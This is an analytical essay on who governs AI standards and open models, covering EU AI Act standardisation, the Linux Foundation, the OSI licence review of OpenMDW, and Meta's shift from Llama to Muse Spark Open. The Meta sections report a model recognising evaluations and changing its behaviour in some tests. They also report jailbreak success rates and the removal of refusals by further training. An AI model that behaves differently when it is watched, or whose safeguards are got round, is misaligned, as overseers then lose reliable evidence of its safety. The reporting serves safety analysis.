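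The work is still far behind schedule. The first standard written for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity went to consultation only in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is due in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and the logging standard is due in May 2027.

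No AI company controls a reference implementation in the way Microsoft did. Several developers sell leading models, and a risk management standard includes nothing like a file that every rival's software must open. The companies also disagree. A rule that providers must monitor every use of a model would suit a seller of closed models but be almost impossible for a developer of open weights to meet, so each has reason to object to the other's drafts. The companies may still all want fewer requirements. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

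Safety standards also need knowledge that companies hold. The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude everyone who builds AI systems. This is a good reason to include engineers when the committee decides how to test a model, but a weaker reason to let their employers decide how much bias is acceptable, which is a question of values. *Standardised bias?* reports the argument that standards bodies lack the legitimacy to settle such questions and may be unable to reach a consensus on them. Mistakes in a safety standard are also harder to notice than mistakes in a file format. A user sees at once when a document won't open, but a job applicant may never learn that a hiring system treated them unfairly.

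### The five questions

| Question | Office Open XML | JTC 21's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly the companies that send experts | Mostly the experts' employers, with EU grants for some public-interest groups |
| Who can change it? | National bodies, by vote | National bodies; the Commission can refuse or withdraw recognition |
| Who checks it? | National bodies review the text; rivals can test the files | The Commission reviews the text; most companies assess their own systems |
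| What does a breach cost? | Possibly government sales | The company must prove compliance some other way |
| Has it ever stopped something a sponsor wanted? | It delayed approval by seven months and forced amendments | Yes, the use of ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood |

The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger evidence of independence than anything in the Android case. It depended on the Commission, which doesn't need the companies' money and had officials following the committee's work. The public still can't see the agendas, the minutes or the names of those present. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

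The dispute also held up work on quality management for more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some of the people it interviewed suspected, without offering proof, that large companies wanted the delay. The late standards were one of the stated reasons for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so companies gained extra time whether or not any of them had caused the delay.

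## The Linux Foundation and the Open Source Initiative

Software foundations mostly give votes directly to the companies that fund them, unlike ISO, where companies have to work through the national bodies that vote. The largest is the Linux Foundation, which began by supporting the Linux operating system and now hosts hundreds of projects, including some of the most widely used tools for building AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a much smaller charity, maintains the definition that most of the software industry uses to decide which licences count as open source. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the OSI to approve a licence that Nvidia had already put on 19 AI models.

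### How companies pay for a foundation

The Linux Foundation is a trade association under US tax law, so its purpose is to advance its members' common business interests. Platinum members have paid $500,000 a year and gold members $100,000, while silver members pay far less, on a scale that rises with their number of employees. Each platinum member appoints a director to the board, and the lower tiers elect a few between them. Individual supporters could also elect directors until January 2016, when the foundation ended the practice soon after Karen Sandler said she would stand. Sandler ran a charity that was funding a lawsuit against VMware, a member company, over Linux's licence. There is no proof that the two events were connected, but the supporters could not block the change.

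Large projects often get a smaller foundation inside the Linux Foundation, with separate members, fees and a charter. Paying companies sit on its governing board, which controls the budget, marketing and membership. Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into the code, run the technical side separately, so that a company can't buy a feature with its membership fee. This protection is limited because the same companies employ many of the maintainers and can move them to other work. The governing board can usually amend the charter by a two-thirds vote if the Linux Foundation agrees.

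The Linux Foundation normally owns the trademark of a project it hosts. Anyone can copy open source code, so the name is one of the few things an owner can still withhold. A company that hands its trademark to a foundation gives up the kind of control that Google kept over the Android name.

### PyTorch's transfer from Meta

PyTorch is a free toolkit that most AI researchers use to build and train models. Meta developed it and controlled it until September 2022, when it moved the project to a new PyTorch Foundation inside the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the first governing board. The maintainers stayed in charge of the code. They hold their positions as individuals, even if they change employers, but many worked for Meta, so the company still had a great deal of influence.

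Meta had a commercial reason to give up control of PyTorch, because other companies are less willing to invest in a toolkit if its owner could later make their investment worthless. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a chip maker could spend $10 million making PyTorch run well on its chips and earn $15 million from the extra sales. If it sees a 50% chance that Meta will later change the code in a way that wipes out those earnings, it expects to earn only $7.5 million and won't invest. If moving PyTorch to a foundation cuts that chance to 10%, it expects $13.5 million and invests. Meta then gets a better toolkit, and the chip maker pays for part of the work.

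Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle tested this idea in 2024 by comparing who contributed to PyTorch before and after the transfer. Meta's contributions fell, those of outside chip makers rose, and those of companies that mainly use PyTorch changed little. The hold-up explanation predicts this pattern, since a chip maker has to fit its product to the code and has the most to lose if the owner turns hostile. However, the size of the effect is hard to judge because ChatGPT came out two months after the transfer, which gave every chip maker a new reason to work on AI software, and Meta began large layoffs that same month.

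Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, found similar motives in 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation. Companies gave up control because they expected outside contributors, lower development costs and more influence over industry standards. The idea didn't always come from the top, and individual developers inside the company often pushed for the donation. Donors often said they were democratising AI. Osborne points out that the software was already open and that the donations transferred the power to govern it. Most of those who received this power were other companies.

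A foundation of this kind can therefore solve a problem between companies without doing anything for the public. If Nvidia wants PyTorch to favour its chips, AMD can object from its seat on the board. But nobody on the board has a commercial reason to propose a safety rule that would cost Nvidia, AMD and Meta money.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation for software that supports AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for the instructions that coding agents read before starting work, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. The three donors became platinum members along with Amazon, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Another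 97 organisations joined in February 2026.

None of the founding projects is a model. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, and a model is worth more to customers when it can use more tools. Sellers of closed models are following Nvidia's complement strategy, except that they give away the connectors and charge for the model. They also face the same hold-up problem. Google would have good reason not to build its products around a protocol that Anthropic could change at will.

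The new foundation's governing board sets the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, while each project controls its own technical decisions. Those decisions matter for safety because an agent with access to email or a bank account can do damage that a chatbot can't. The Model Context Protocol's specification directs developers to get a user's consent before a tool runs, but states that the protocol can't enforce this, so enforcement depends on the companies that build products with it.

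### Safety and neutrality at the foundations

Linux Foundation charters deal mainly with fees, votes, trademarks, competition law and conduct, and don't set tests that a model or an agent must pass. There is no known case of the Linux Foundation or one of its AI foundations refusing a sponsor, a project or a release on safety grounds. Some of this has an innocent explanation. PyTorch's maintainers publish a general toolkit and can't know what people will train with it, just as the publisher of a chemistry textbook can't vet its readers.

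The foundation can exclude people when it has to. In October 2024, Linux developers removed about a dozen Russian maintainers from the project's official list, losing experienced contributors. Sanctions law forced that decision, but nobody has forced a similar one about dangerous AI.

It is also easier for the Linux Foundation to stay neutral between its members than on how governments should regulate them. RedMonk names the foundation among the signatories of the July 2026 letter in which Nvidia's chief executive opposed restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, but Anthropic did not. The foundation had therefore publicly taken a position that Anthropic, a founder of its newest AI body, had not. The foundation may sincerely believe that open models are good for the world, and an open source organisation could be expected to have an opinion. But its opinion matched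 the commercial interest of most of its large members, so the letter is weak evidence of what it would do if its beliefs and their interests conflicted.

The PyTorch Foundation lent its name more directly. In October 2026 its website carried PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team promoting Meta's new model. The post called the model "a top open source choice for safety" because it had received extra training to resist misuse, but cited no test result to support the claim. The words "open source" were also doubtful, since Meta had released the weights under its own licence. The byline named Meta, and much of the post described how PyTorch software made the model run faster, but a reader who saw the post on the site of a supposedly neutral foundation could still take it for the foundation's own judgement.

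### Who defines open source AI

The OSI adopted its Open Source Definition in 1998. Its ten conditions, as listed by Mozilla, include access to source code, free redistribution, and no discrimination against any group of people or field of endeavour. Source code is enough to understand and change ordinary software, but a model's behaviour also comes from its training data, which the developer may have no right to share. The OSI consulted for about two years on how to handle this and published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

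To meet the AI definition, a developer must release the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must disclose where the data came from, how it was selected and processed, and where others can get any of it that is public or on sale. The data itself can stay private, which was the main compromise. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and a developer who may lawfully train on copyrighted web pages may not be allowed to distribute copies of them. If the OSI had required the data itself, it would have excluded nearly all large language models and many medical models.

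Free-software advocates thought this conceded too much. The Free Software Foundation, which has campaigned for users' rights over software since 1985, held that a machine-learning system is free only if its training data is free too. Others argued that people who have only a description of the data can't reproduce the model, and so can't fully study or change it. They have a point, because the meaning of "substantially equivalent" is very much open to dispute. Two models trained on similar data can have different flaws, and researchers often want to trace those flaws.

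Meta objected from the other direction, calling the OSI a partner but saying that there was "no single open source AI definition". Its Llama models didn't meet the OSI's definition, and Meta had a strong financial reason to dislike the data requirement, since a detailed list of training material would be very useful to anyone planning to sue it for copyright infringement. Open source is harder to define for AI models than for programs, but Meta could have called its models open-weight without waiting for anyone to settle the definition.

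The data requirement has some value for safety. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment on Olmo, a model that the non-profit institute Ai2 released with its full training data. Researchers added new information to the data and watched the model memorise or forget it during training. With the same access, an outsider could check whether a developer had filtered out material about making weapons. If the developer only describes the data, the outsider has to trust the description. The definition doesn't require safety testing, so a dangerous model could meet it.

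### Who pays the OSI and who can overrule it

The OSI's sponsors have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a charity, supported its work on the AI definition. According to its board minutes for January 2026 (Open Source Initiative, 2026), the OSI had a short financial runway because it was late in securing its next Sloan grant. The February minutes record that fundraising had gone well since the start of the year but that there was "still a lot to do". Staff at an organisation in that position could worry about offending a sponsor even if no sponsor threatened it. Even so, the OSI published a definition that Meta disliked and that few commercial models meet, which is some evidence that its sponsors don't dictate its decisions.

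The OSI's members have little power over it either. Their votes in board elections are advisory, and the board makes the final appointments. In the 2025 election, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, and Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy ran on a reform platform that included repealing the AI definition. The OSI left them out of the results because they hadn't signed its board agreement in the required form. The agreement obliged directors to support the board's decisions in public. The OSI then paused its 2026 election and set up a working group to review its governance. The group was due to make recommendations by September, and the Open Source Initiative's *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026) gave an update on 2 December.

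The OSI supports openness. Its September post summarises scores of businesses' argument that open weights widen access and preserve competition, and adds, "This is all true." Both the OSI and Nvidia favour more openness, but the OSI goes further than Nvidia and wants companies to open more than the weights.

### Why an open source licence can't ban harmful uses

The ban on discriminating against fields of endeavour means that a licence can't be open source if it includes safety restrictions, such as forbidding people to use a model for designing weapons or for mass surveillance. This rules out even the carefully drafted list of prohibited uses in the licence for BLOOM, a language model that the international research project BigScience released in 2022.

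Programmers had practical reasons for the rule against restricting how software is used. Someone who combines a hundred pieces of software can't check a hundred lists of forbidden uses, and people disagree about what is harmful. One well-known software licence required users to do good and not evil with the program. IBM's lawyers asked for an exception, and the licence's author has said that he gave the company permission to use it for evil. The clause was unenforceable, but IBM's lawyers still had to spend time on it.

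Companies can also present a commercial restriction as a responsible one. A developer that bans "harmful" uses may define them broadly enough to cover building a rival product. The open source rule disqualifies any licence with such restrictions, so nobody has to work out the developer's motive. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Fontana argues that unfamiliar, restrictive and poorly drafted model licences create legal risks that a real open source licence doesn't.

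Advocates of use restrictions reply that a licence gives the developer grounds to sue and lets a reputable company's lawyers tell its engineers which uses are prohibited. That may well deter an ordinary business, but it is unlikely to deter somebody planning an attack, who is already breaking the criminal law.

The conflict between open source and safety is real but limited. The OSI's definition restricts what a licence can demand of users, which rules out one useful safety measure, a term requiring anyone who builds on a model to keep its safeguards in place. Developers can still filter the training data, test the model before release or decide not to release it, and governments can prohibit harmful uses whatever the licence permits.

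### A licence for models

Companies had been releasing models under licences designed for software, which didn't clearly cover weights and data. The Linux Foundation created OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights, to address this. According to its Hugging Face post, *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, the foundation developed the licence with Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft and hoped to make it the standard permissive licence for models. The foundation released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026 and announced that Nvidia would adopt it for four families of models (Linux Foundation, 2026).

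The Linux Foundation's Michael Dolan submitted the licence to the OSI's public review list on 13 August. Dolan (2026) explains in *For Approval* that it covers whatever the developer supplies, including weights, code, data and documentation, under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law. Users can do what they like with the materials, provided they pass on the licence and any notices of origin. The licence gives the developer no control over what people generate with the model. Nvidia gains from terms like these because any restriction on a free model could deter someone from buying the chips to run it.

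OpenMDW applies only to the materials that a company chooses to release, so it doesn't require any information about training data. A model could therefore carry an OSI-approved licence and still fail the OSI's definition of open source AI. Lawyers would understand the difference, but companies might not explain it in their marketing. Approval could also have legal value. The Linux Foundation writes in *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* that it intended the licence to match the EU AI Act's references to free and open source licences.

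The main dispute was about lawsuits. In version 1.0, users who sued over patents in the model lost their rights under the licence. Version 1.1 extends this to copyright suits. Dolan called this the only substantive change and attributed it to "feedback from corporate legal teams". Those teams had reason to worry about copyright, because Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books, and many programmers believe that AI companies trained on their code without respecting its licence.

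Fontana raised the objection within an hour of the submission. If a programmer who uses an Nvidia model at work found that it reproduces their code and sued, they would lose the right to use the model and any software that came with it. A claim against anyone, not just Nvidia, that the model infringes copyright would be enough. Familiar licences such as Apache 2.0 end only the patent rights of someone who sues over patents. Two days later Fontana added that the clause could discriminate against open source developers, because it would punish them for enforcing OSI-approved licences.

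Kevin Fleming, another participant, pointed out that a programmer can read software to see whether it contains copied code, but usually has to run a model to show that it has copied something. Programmers who sue lose permission to run the model. A court could probably order the developer to provide access, but the lawsuit would first have to reach that stage.

Pamela Chestek, an open source lawyer, found a second problem in a clause that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. If this is a duty, a user who hasn't cleared the rights to everything in the training data has broken the licence and could lose it. Nobody could clear all those rights for a large language model, so Chestek would not tell a client that this was an acceptable open source licence. The Linux Foundation answered in *For Approval* that the clause only allocates risk, and offered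 to explain this in its FAQ.

Dolan's best argument was precedent. Simon Phipps, a former OSI president, wrote in *For Approval* that he had seen no evidence of an approved licence under which a copyright claim ended anyone's rights (Phipps, 2026). The next day Dolan produced one, a licence from the library organisation OCLC. Josh Berkus thought the list would have approved the clause without much argument ten years earlier. Fontana, who was on the OSI's board then, doubted it. Berkus may be right, but the clause would have mattered much less at the time, because few people had reason to think that a program they used contained their own work. Any programmer who has published code can now reasonably suspect that an AI model contains some of it.

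The argument then moved to what the OSI should judge. The Linux Foundation complained that its critics were raising policy matters that the definition doesn't cover. In a message that Fontana quoted, OSI director McCoy Smith wrote that AI licences have to satisfy both the general definition and the AI definition, and asked anyone who wanted a further test to explain it. Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, proposed asking whether a licence encourages sharing, because companies had "gamed" the definition with licences that met its wording and still gave one party superior rights. Such a test would be harder for a company's lawyers to draft around, but it would also give the board more discretion, which is an improvement only if the board is independent.

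The Linux Foundation had strengthened its position by waiting to apply. In June 2025, Winslow (2025) explained in *OpenMDW license* that the foundation wanted to point to wider use before applying. By 31 August 2026, OpenMDW (2026) counted 48 models and groups of releases from 12 publishers. The foundation could then argue that changing the text would not affect models already released, which keep their original licence. Waiting was not improper, since reviewers do find evidence of use helpful. But the OSI was in much the same position as the national bodies at ISO, which received a finished text from a sponsor whose customers already depended on it.

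The discussion had passed 90 messages when RedMonk wrote about it, and RedMonk's analysts thought the objections might still defeat the application. The OSI seems to have reached no decision by early December 2026. It is also legally unresolved whether copyright applies to weights at all. If it doesn't, a user may not need a copyright licence to copy them, and the developer would have to rely on the licence as a contract.

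Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer, was the most persistent critic of OpenMDW, even though IBM, which owns Red Hat, helped to develop the licence and has released models under it. His criticism is encouraging evidence that corporate funding doesn't always determine what a company's employees say in a public forum. It helped that the OSI holds its reviews on an open mailing list, whereas JTC 21 keeps its discussions private.

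### The five questions

| Question | Linux Foundation charters | OSI definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Member companies | Corporate sponsors, individual members and charitable grants |
| Who can change it? | Governing boards, with the Linux Foundation's consent | The OSI's board |
| Who checks it? | The foundation and its member companies | Volunteers and directors review licences in public |
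| What does a breach cost? | Membership or use of the trademark | Public criticism and loss of OSI approval |
| Has it ever stopped something a sponsor wanted? | No known case on safety grounds | It denied Meta's Llama the open source label, but Llama's release went ahead |

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does reject licences. In June 2026 it turned down a Russian translation of a licence it had already approved. Rejecting OpenMDW would be much harder, because Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft back the applicant and the OSI needs money. Even a rejection wouldn't take any models off the market. The OSI has no trademark on the words "open source", and Nvidia could keep using OpenMDW without approval.

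A rejection would also have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. The reviewers were protecting programmers' freedom to use software and to defend their copyright, and they acted more independently than the foundations have acted on safety. Under the OSI's rules, a licence can pass only if it places no limits on building weapons.

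## Meta from Llama to Muse Spark Open

The Open Source Initiative won't approve a licence that restricts what people do with a model, and Meta has put such restrictions in the licences of most of its large models since 2023. Meta also writes the safety framework its models must pass and decides whether they pass. It gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it had little to lose when it began giving away the weights of its Llama models. In April 2026 it launched a closed model called Muse Spark, and six months later it released the weights of a newer version. Its safety rules and commercial position both changed over this period.

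### Why Zuckerberg opened Llama

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and the weights leaked within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that allowed commercial use. When Meta released the much larger Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the policy in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

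One of his reasons was fear of depending on a rival, which is much the same reason Google had bought Android. Meta reaches most people through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and Zuckerberg complained in the letter about Apple's fees and about products that its rules had blocked. Meta had estimated in 2022 that a single privacy change by Apple would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year. If another company controlled the best AI models, Meta could end up in the same position.

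Zuckerberg also argued that Meta could give Llama away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". He said outside developers would improve Llama and build tools for it, and Meta could use the results in its own products. He compared this with Meta's decision to publish its server designs, which he said had saved the company billions of dollars because suppliers standardised on them.

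The letter also argued that openness helps safety, because outsiders can inspect an open model, and large institutions can run it on more computers than a criminal can, so they should be able to keep the criminal in check. The argument is fairly persuasive for spam and hacking, where defenders can use the same model to filter messages or repair software. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because having more computers than the attacker doesn't stop an outbreak.

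In an April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg said Meta would stop releasing its models openly if a model's capabilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. His commercial argument for open release would also no longer hold if Meta started selling access to its models.

### The Llama licence and the military

Almost anyone could use Llama commercially without paying, but the licence included terms that protected Meta's business without improving safety. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released a version had to ask for permission to use it, and Meta could refuse. Only a handful of companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta. The licence also required developers to display Llama's name and, until Llama 3.1, barred them from using its output to improve other language models.

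The safety terms were in a separate acceptable use policy, which banned uses such as writing malicious code, operating critical infrastructure, military work and espionage. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but the researchers already had their own copy of the model.

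Three days later Meta announced that US national security agencies and defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. It made similar exceptions for some allied governments and added more in 2025. There is a reasonable case for treating democracies' armed forces differently, and a complete ban on military use may have been too broad from the start. But the ban hadn't stopped the Chinese researchers, and Meta waived it for contractors whose lawyers would have made them obey it. Meta is not known to have sued anyone over a prohibited use of Llama.

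### The turn towards closed models

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 and said it expected to update it. The framework sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk, and Meta promised not to release a model in the top two categories unless it could reduce the risk.

By then Meta was losing its lead in open-weight models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a stronger model than Meta's in January. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April, and Meta postponed the largest version. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) calls the loss of the open-weight lead to DeepSeek "the real wake-up call" for Meta. Meta bought 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI, at a valuation of about $30 billion, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

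In his essay *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The Decoder took this to mean that Meta probably wouldn't release its most advanced models. On a call the same day, Zuckerberg gave investors a commercial reason for caution. He said some models were getting too big for most people to run, and Meta was wrestling with whether sharing them would mainly help its competitors.

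In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first new model in a year. *Life After Llama* describes it as a turn away from open weights and notes that it led on some health and image-related tests but lagged in coding. Meta then began offering developers access to its models through its own programming interface. The developer page for Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists this service beside a coding product, Muse Code. Two years after Zuckerberg's letter, Meta did have model sales that a free release could reduce.

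### A high-risk model and its safeguards

Meta tested whether Muse Spark could help with chemical and biological weapons or with hacking, and whether it might behave in ways that could undermine human control. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) rated the model's chemical and biological capability as "high risk" before safeguards. Meta chose this rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model would contribute materially to an attack, though it hadn't shown that the model would enable one.

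Meta added safeguards and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter people who persistently tried to misuse it, and monitored suspicious users over long periods. The lower rating applied to Muse Spark inside Meta AI, the company's chatbot, where Meta could see what people asked and cut them off.

Muse Spark's refusals worked well against straightforward requests. It refused 98% of those in BioTIER, a test that includes requests for information useful for making biological weapons, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta ran that test on its whole hosted system, so the result doesn't show what the weights would do by themselves. Muse Spark did worse against persistent attackers. In a broader test of prohibited requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several messages succeeded 44.6% of the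 time, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Monitoring is valuable against such attacks because someone who keeps trying gives the host more chances to notice.

Another difficulty was that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that it did so at a higher rate than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta then found evidence that this recognition had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of the three were about dangerous capabilities. That is mildly reassuring, but Meta concedes that behavioural tests can't rule out that a model is sophisticated enough to make its results look credible.

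In May 2026, Wang said that Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing". Meta's safety report supports this. Two of the three safeguards exist only on Meta's servers, and anyone with the weights could have removed the third by training the model further.

### What the frameworks require of an open release

Just before the launch, Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is dated 7 April 2026 and includes a change log.

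| Subject | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for high or critical risk | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat? | Would it "substantially contribute to" one? |
| Critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower risk | Release | Deploy |
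| Closed model that Meta later opens | No duty to update a safety report | Update the safety report promptly |

Meta's post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (8 April 2026) called the new framework "more rigorous". That is true of the test for high risk, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack without being essential to it. The new framework also added loss of human control as a risk and required Meta to publish safety reports. Its rules on what Meta must do about a risk are more permissive, but the change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 framework also allowed a release once Meta had reduced the risk to moderate.

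The timing is a bigger concern. Meta published its new rule for high-risk models a day before it announced the safety report for such a model, so it very probably wrote the rule knowing that it would need it. Some of the framework's limits raise the same concern. One is a maximum score of 50% on a test of whether a model misbehaves while working as an agent. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta may have had a good reason to choose 50%, but the limit is so close to its own model's score that Meta appears to have fitted it to the result.

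The April framework is stricter about open weights than about hosted models. When Meta tests the safeguards on a hosted model, it considers attackers who can only send messages, but for open weights it must also consider attackers who can train the model further. Before releasing weights, Meta must train a copy in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get the model to do. These are the right tests for an open release because they require Meta to assume that someone will attack the weights directly.

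For a high-risk model, the framework also requires tighter control over access to the weights, to prevent theft or tampering. Meta can't control access to weights it has published. An open release can therefore satisfy the framework only if the safeguards built into the weights reduce the risk to moderate without any safeguards on Meta's servers.

By October 2026 Meta was using a third document, the Superintelligence Scaling Framework. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta didn't say in that announcement whether the April rules about further training still applied. It also didn't state the thresholds, so outsiders can learn from the quoted statement only that Meta approved its own model.

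### From the August essay to the October weights

Zuckerberg announced the return to open weights on 10 August 2026, in an essay called *The Future is for Everyone*. He said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that its new division was operating. He mainly argued that safety comes from a balance of power. If one person had a superhuman hacker, he wrote, most computer systems would be at risk, but if everyone had one, people could use them to find and fix the flaws. He thought it would be most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

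He was less sure about biology. He wrote that malicious people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it pays less than hacking. He wanted governments to control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful cases began to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". That can work for a hosted model, which the company can restrict after the first bad case, but it works poorly for open weights because the attacker and any imitators may already have a copy.

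Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, on the same day. It has 30 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's catalogue page, *Muse Glimmer*, lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no limits on use. Wang said at the time that Meta was preparing to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched that month. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out in early September, Meta wouldn't say whether it would release the weights.

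In October Meta unveiled Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it intended to keep proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). A few days later, on 15 October, it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta says two Apple desktop computers can run it. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places it well ahead of other American open-weight models but behind the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

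The licence is more commercial than Llama's, because Meta has moved from keeping a free model away from competitors towards charging successful customers for it. As Lambert summarises it, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta before they can use the model in products. Other developers of open models have similar terms, which help them claim a share of the revenue when another company hosts their model and charges for access. Llama's limit of 700 million users excluded a few giant rivals, whereas the new threshold, equivalent to $240 million a year, is within reach of thousands of ordinary companies.

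Developers must also display "Built with Muse" and accept a use policy. Mixpeek, which sells search software, says that people have to agree to the terms before they can download the model from Hugging Face. Lambert notes that almost nobody complied with Llama's equivalent branding rule, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

The conditions extend to the model's output, which leaves it legally unclear whether people can safely use that output to train other models, a practice called distillation. Zuckerberg had defended distillation in his August essay on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", but Meta is evidently less willing to apply that principle to its own model's output.

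### Does the safety rating carry over to downloadable weights?

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it. According to the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, the aim was to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". In the card, Meta also recommends that developers add their own guardrails. A bank building a customer service tool will probably add them, but a person planning an attack has no reason to.

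Meta put its detailed test results in the model card. In the announcement, it says that it evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It doesn't say there whether it also tested copies whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. Those results matter most, because a high refusal rate in the model Meta shipped is little indication of how an attacker's modified copy would behave.

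The April framework's criteria show how much a safety rating can depend on hosting. Meta said a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of BioTIER's requests, and at least 40% when an attacker uses typical methods to get round the safeguards. Suppose a model only just meets the second figure and each attempt is independent. An attacker then succeeds on the first attempt 60% of the time, within two attempts 84% of the time, and within three about 94% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the exact numbers will differ. On Meta's servers, each attempt gives Meta's monitoring system another chance to detect the attacker and close the account, but an attacker running the model at home can try a thousand times undetected.

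The attacker can also train the refusals away. PyTorch supported further training of Muse Spark Open from the first day, which helps companies adapt the model to their own code. Training a model this size takes far more computing power than running it, so few people could do it alone, but one capable group could do it and share the result with everyone else.

So the April rating doesn't automatically apply to the open model. Muse Spark reached "moderate or lower" with all three safeguards in place, and an open release loses the two that run on Meta's servers. To give the open model the same rating, Meta would need to show that the refusals survive further training, that the model is no longer dangerous without them, or that it adds little to what people can already download. The announcement doesn't make clear which of these Meta relied on.

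Meta promised that a full evaluation report would be "available soon", but it doesn't seem to have published one by early December, seven weeks after the release. The company had described Muse Spark's safety report on 8 April and dated the full document 28 April, 20 days later. The delay matters more this time because Meta can't withdraw the weights if a reader of the report finds a serious flaw.

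### Three explanations for the reversal

In May, Meta's chief AI officer thought Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release, but in October the company released the weights of a newer version. Meta may have developed better safeguards. The release may also have added less danger than it would have in May, because comparable models were already public. Or Meta may have needed an open model for commercial reasons. More than one of these explanations could be true.

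The extra safety training is the main evidence for better safeguards. Lambert thinks that Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with more safety training, and that this training lowered its score on a general index of model ability by only one point. A company that cared nothing for safety could have skipped the training, but a company that only wanted to avoid criticism would also add a safeguard that reduced performance so little.

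This kind of training was probably not enough. Refusals added late in training are among the easiest safeguards to remove. Filtering the training data holds up better against hostile fine-tuning, but Meta's announcement mentions only safety training. If Meta had filtered dangerous biology out of the data, it would have had good reason to say so. On the evidence so far, better safeguards could explain why the model is harder for casual users to misuse, but not why it would be safe against determined ones.

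The second explanation depends on marginal risk, the extra danger a release creates given what people can already get. Strong models were already public by October, since Kimi K3 had come out in July and GLM 5.3 in August. A model weaker than both may add little danger, but general ability is a poor guide to dangerous ability, because a model that is good at coding isn't necessarily good at biology.

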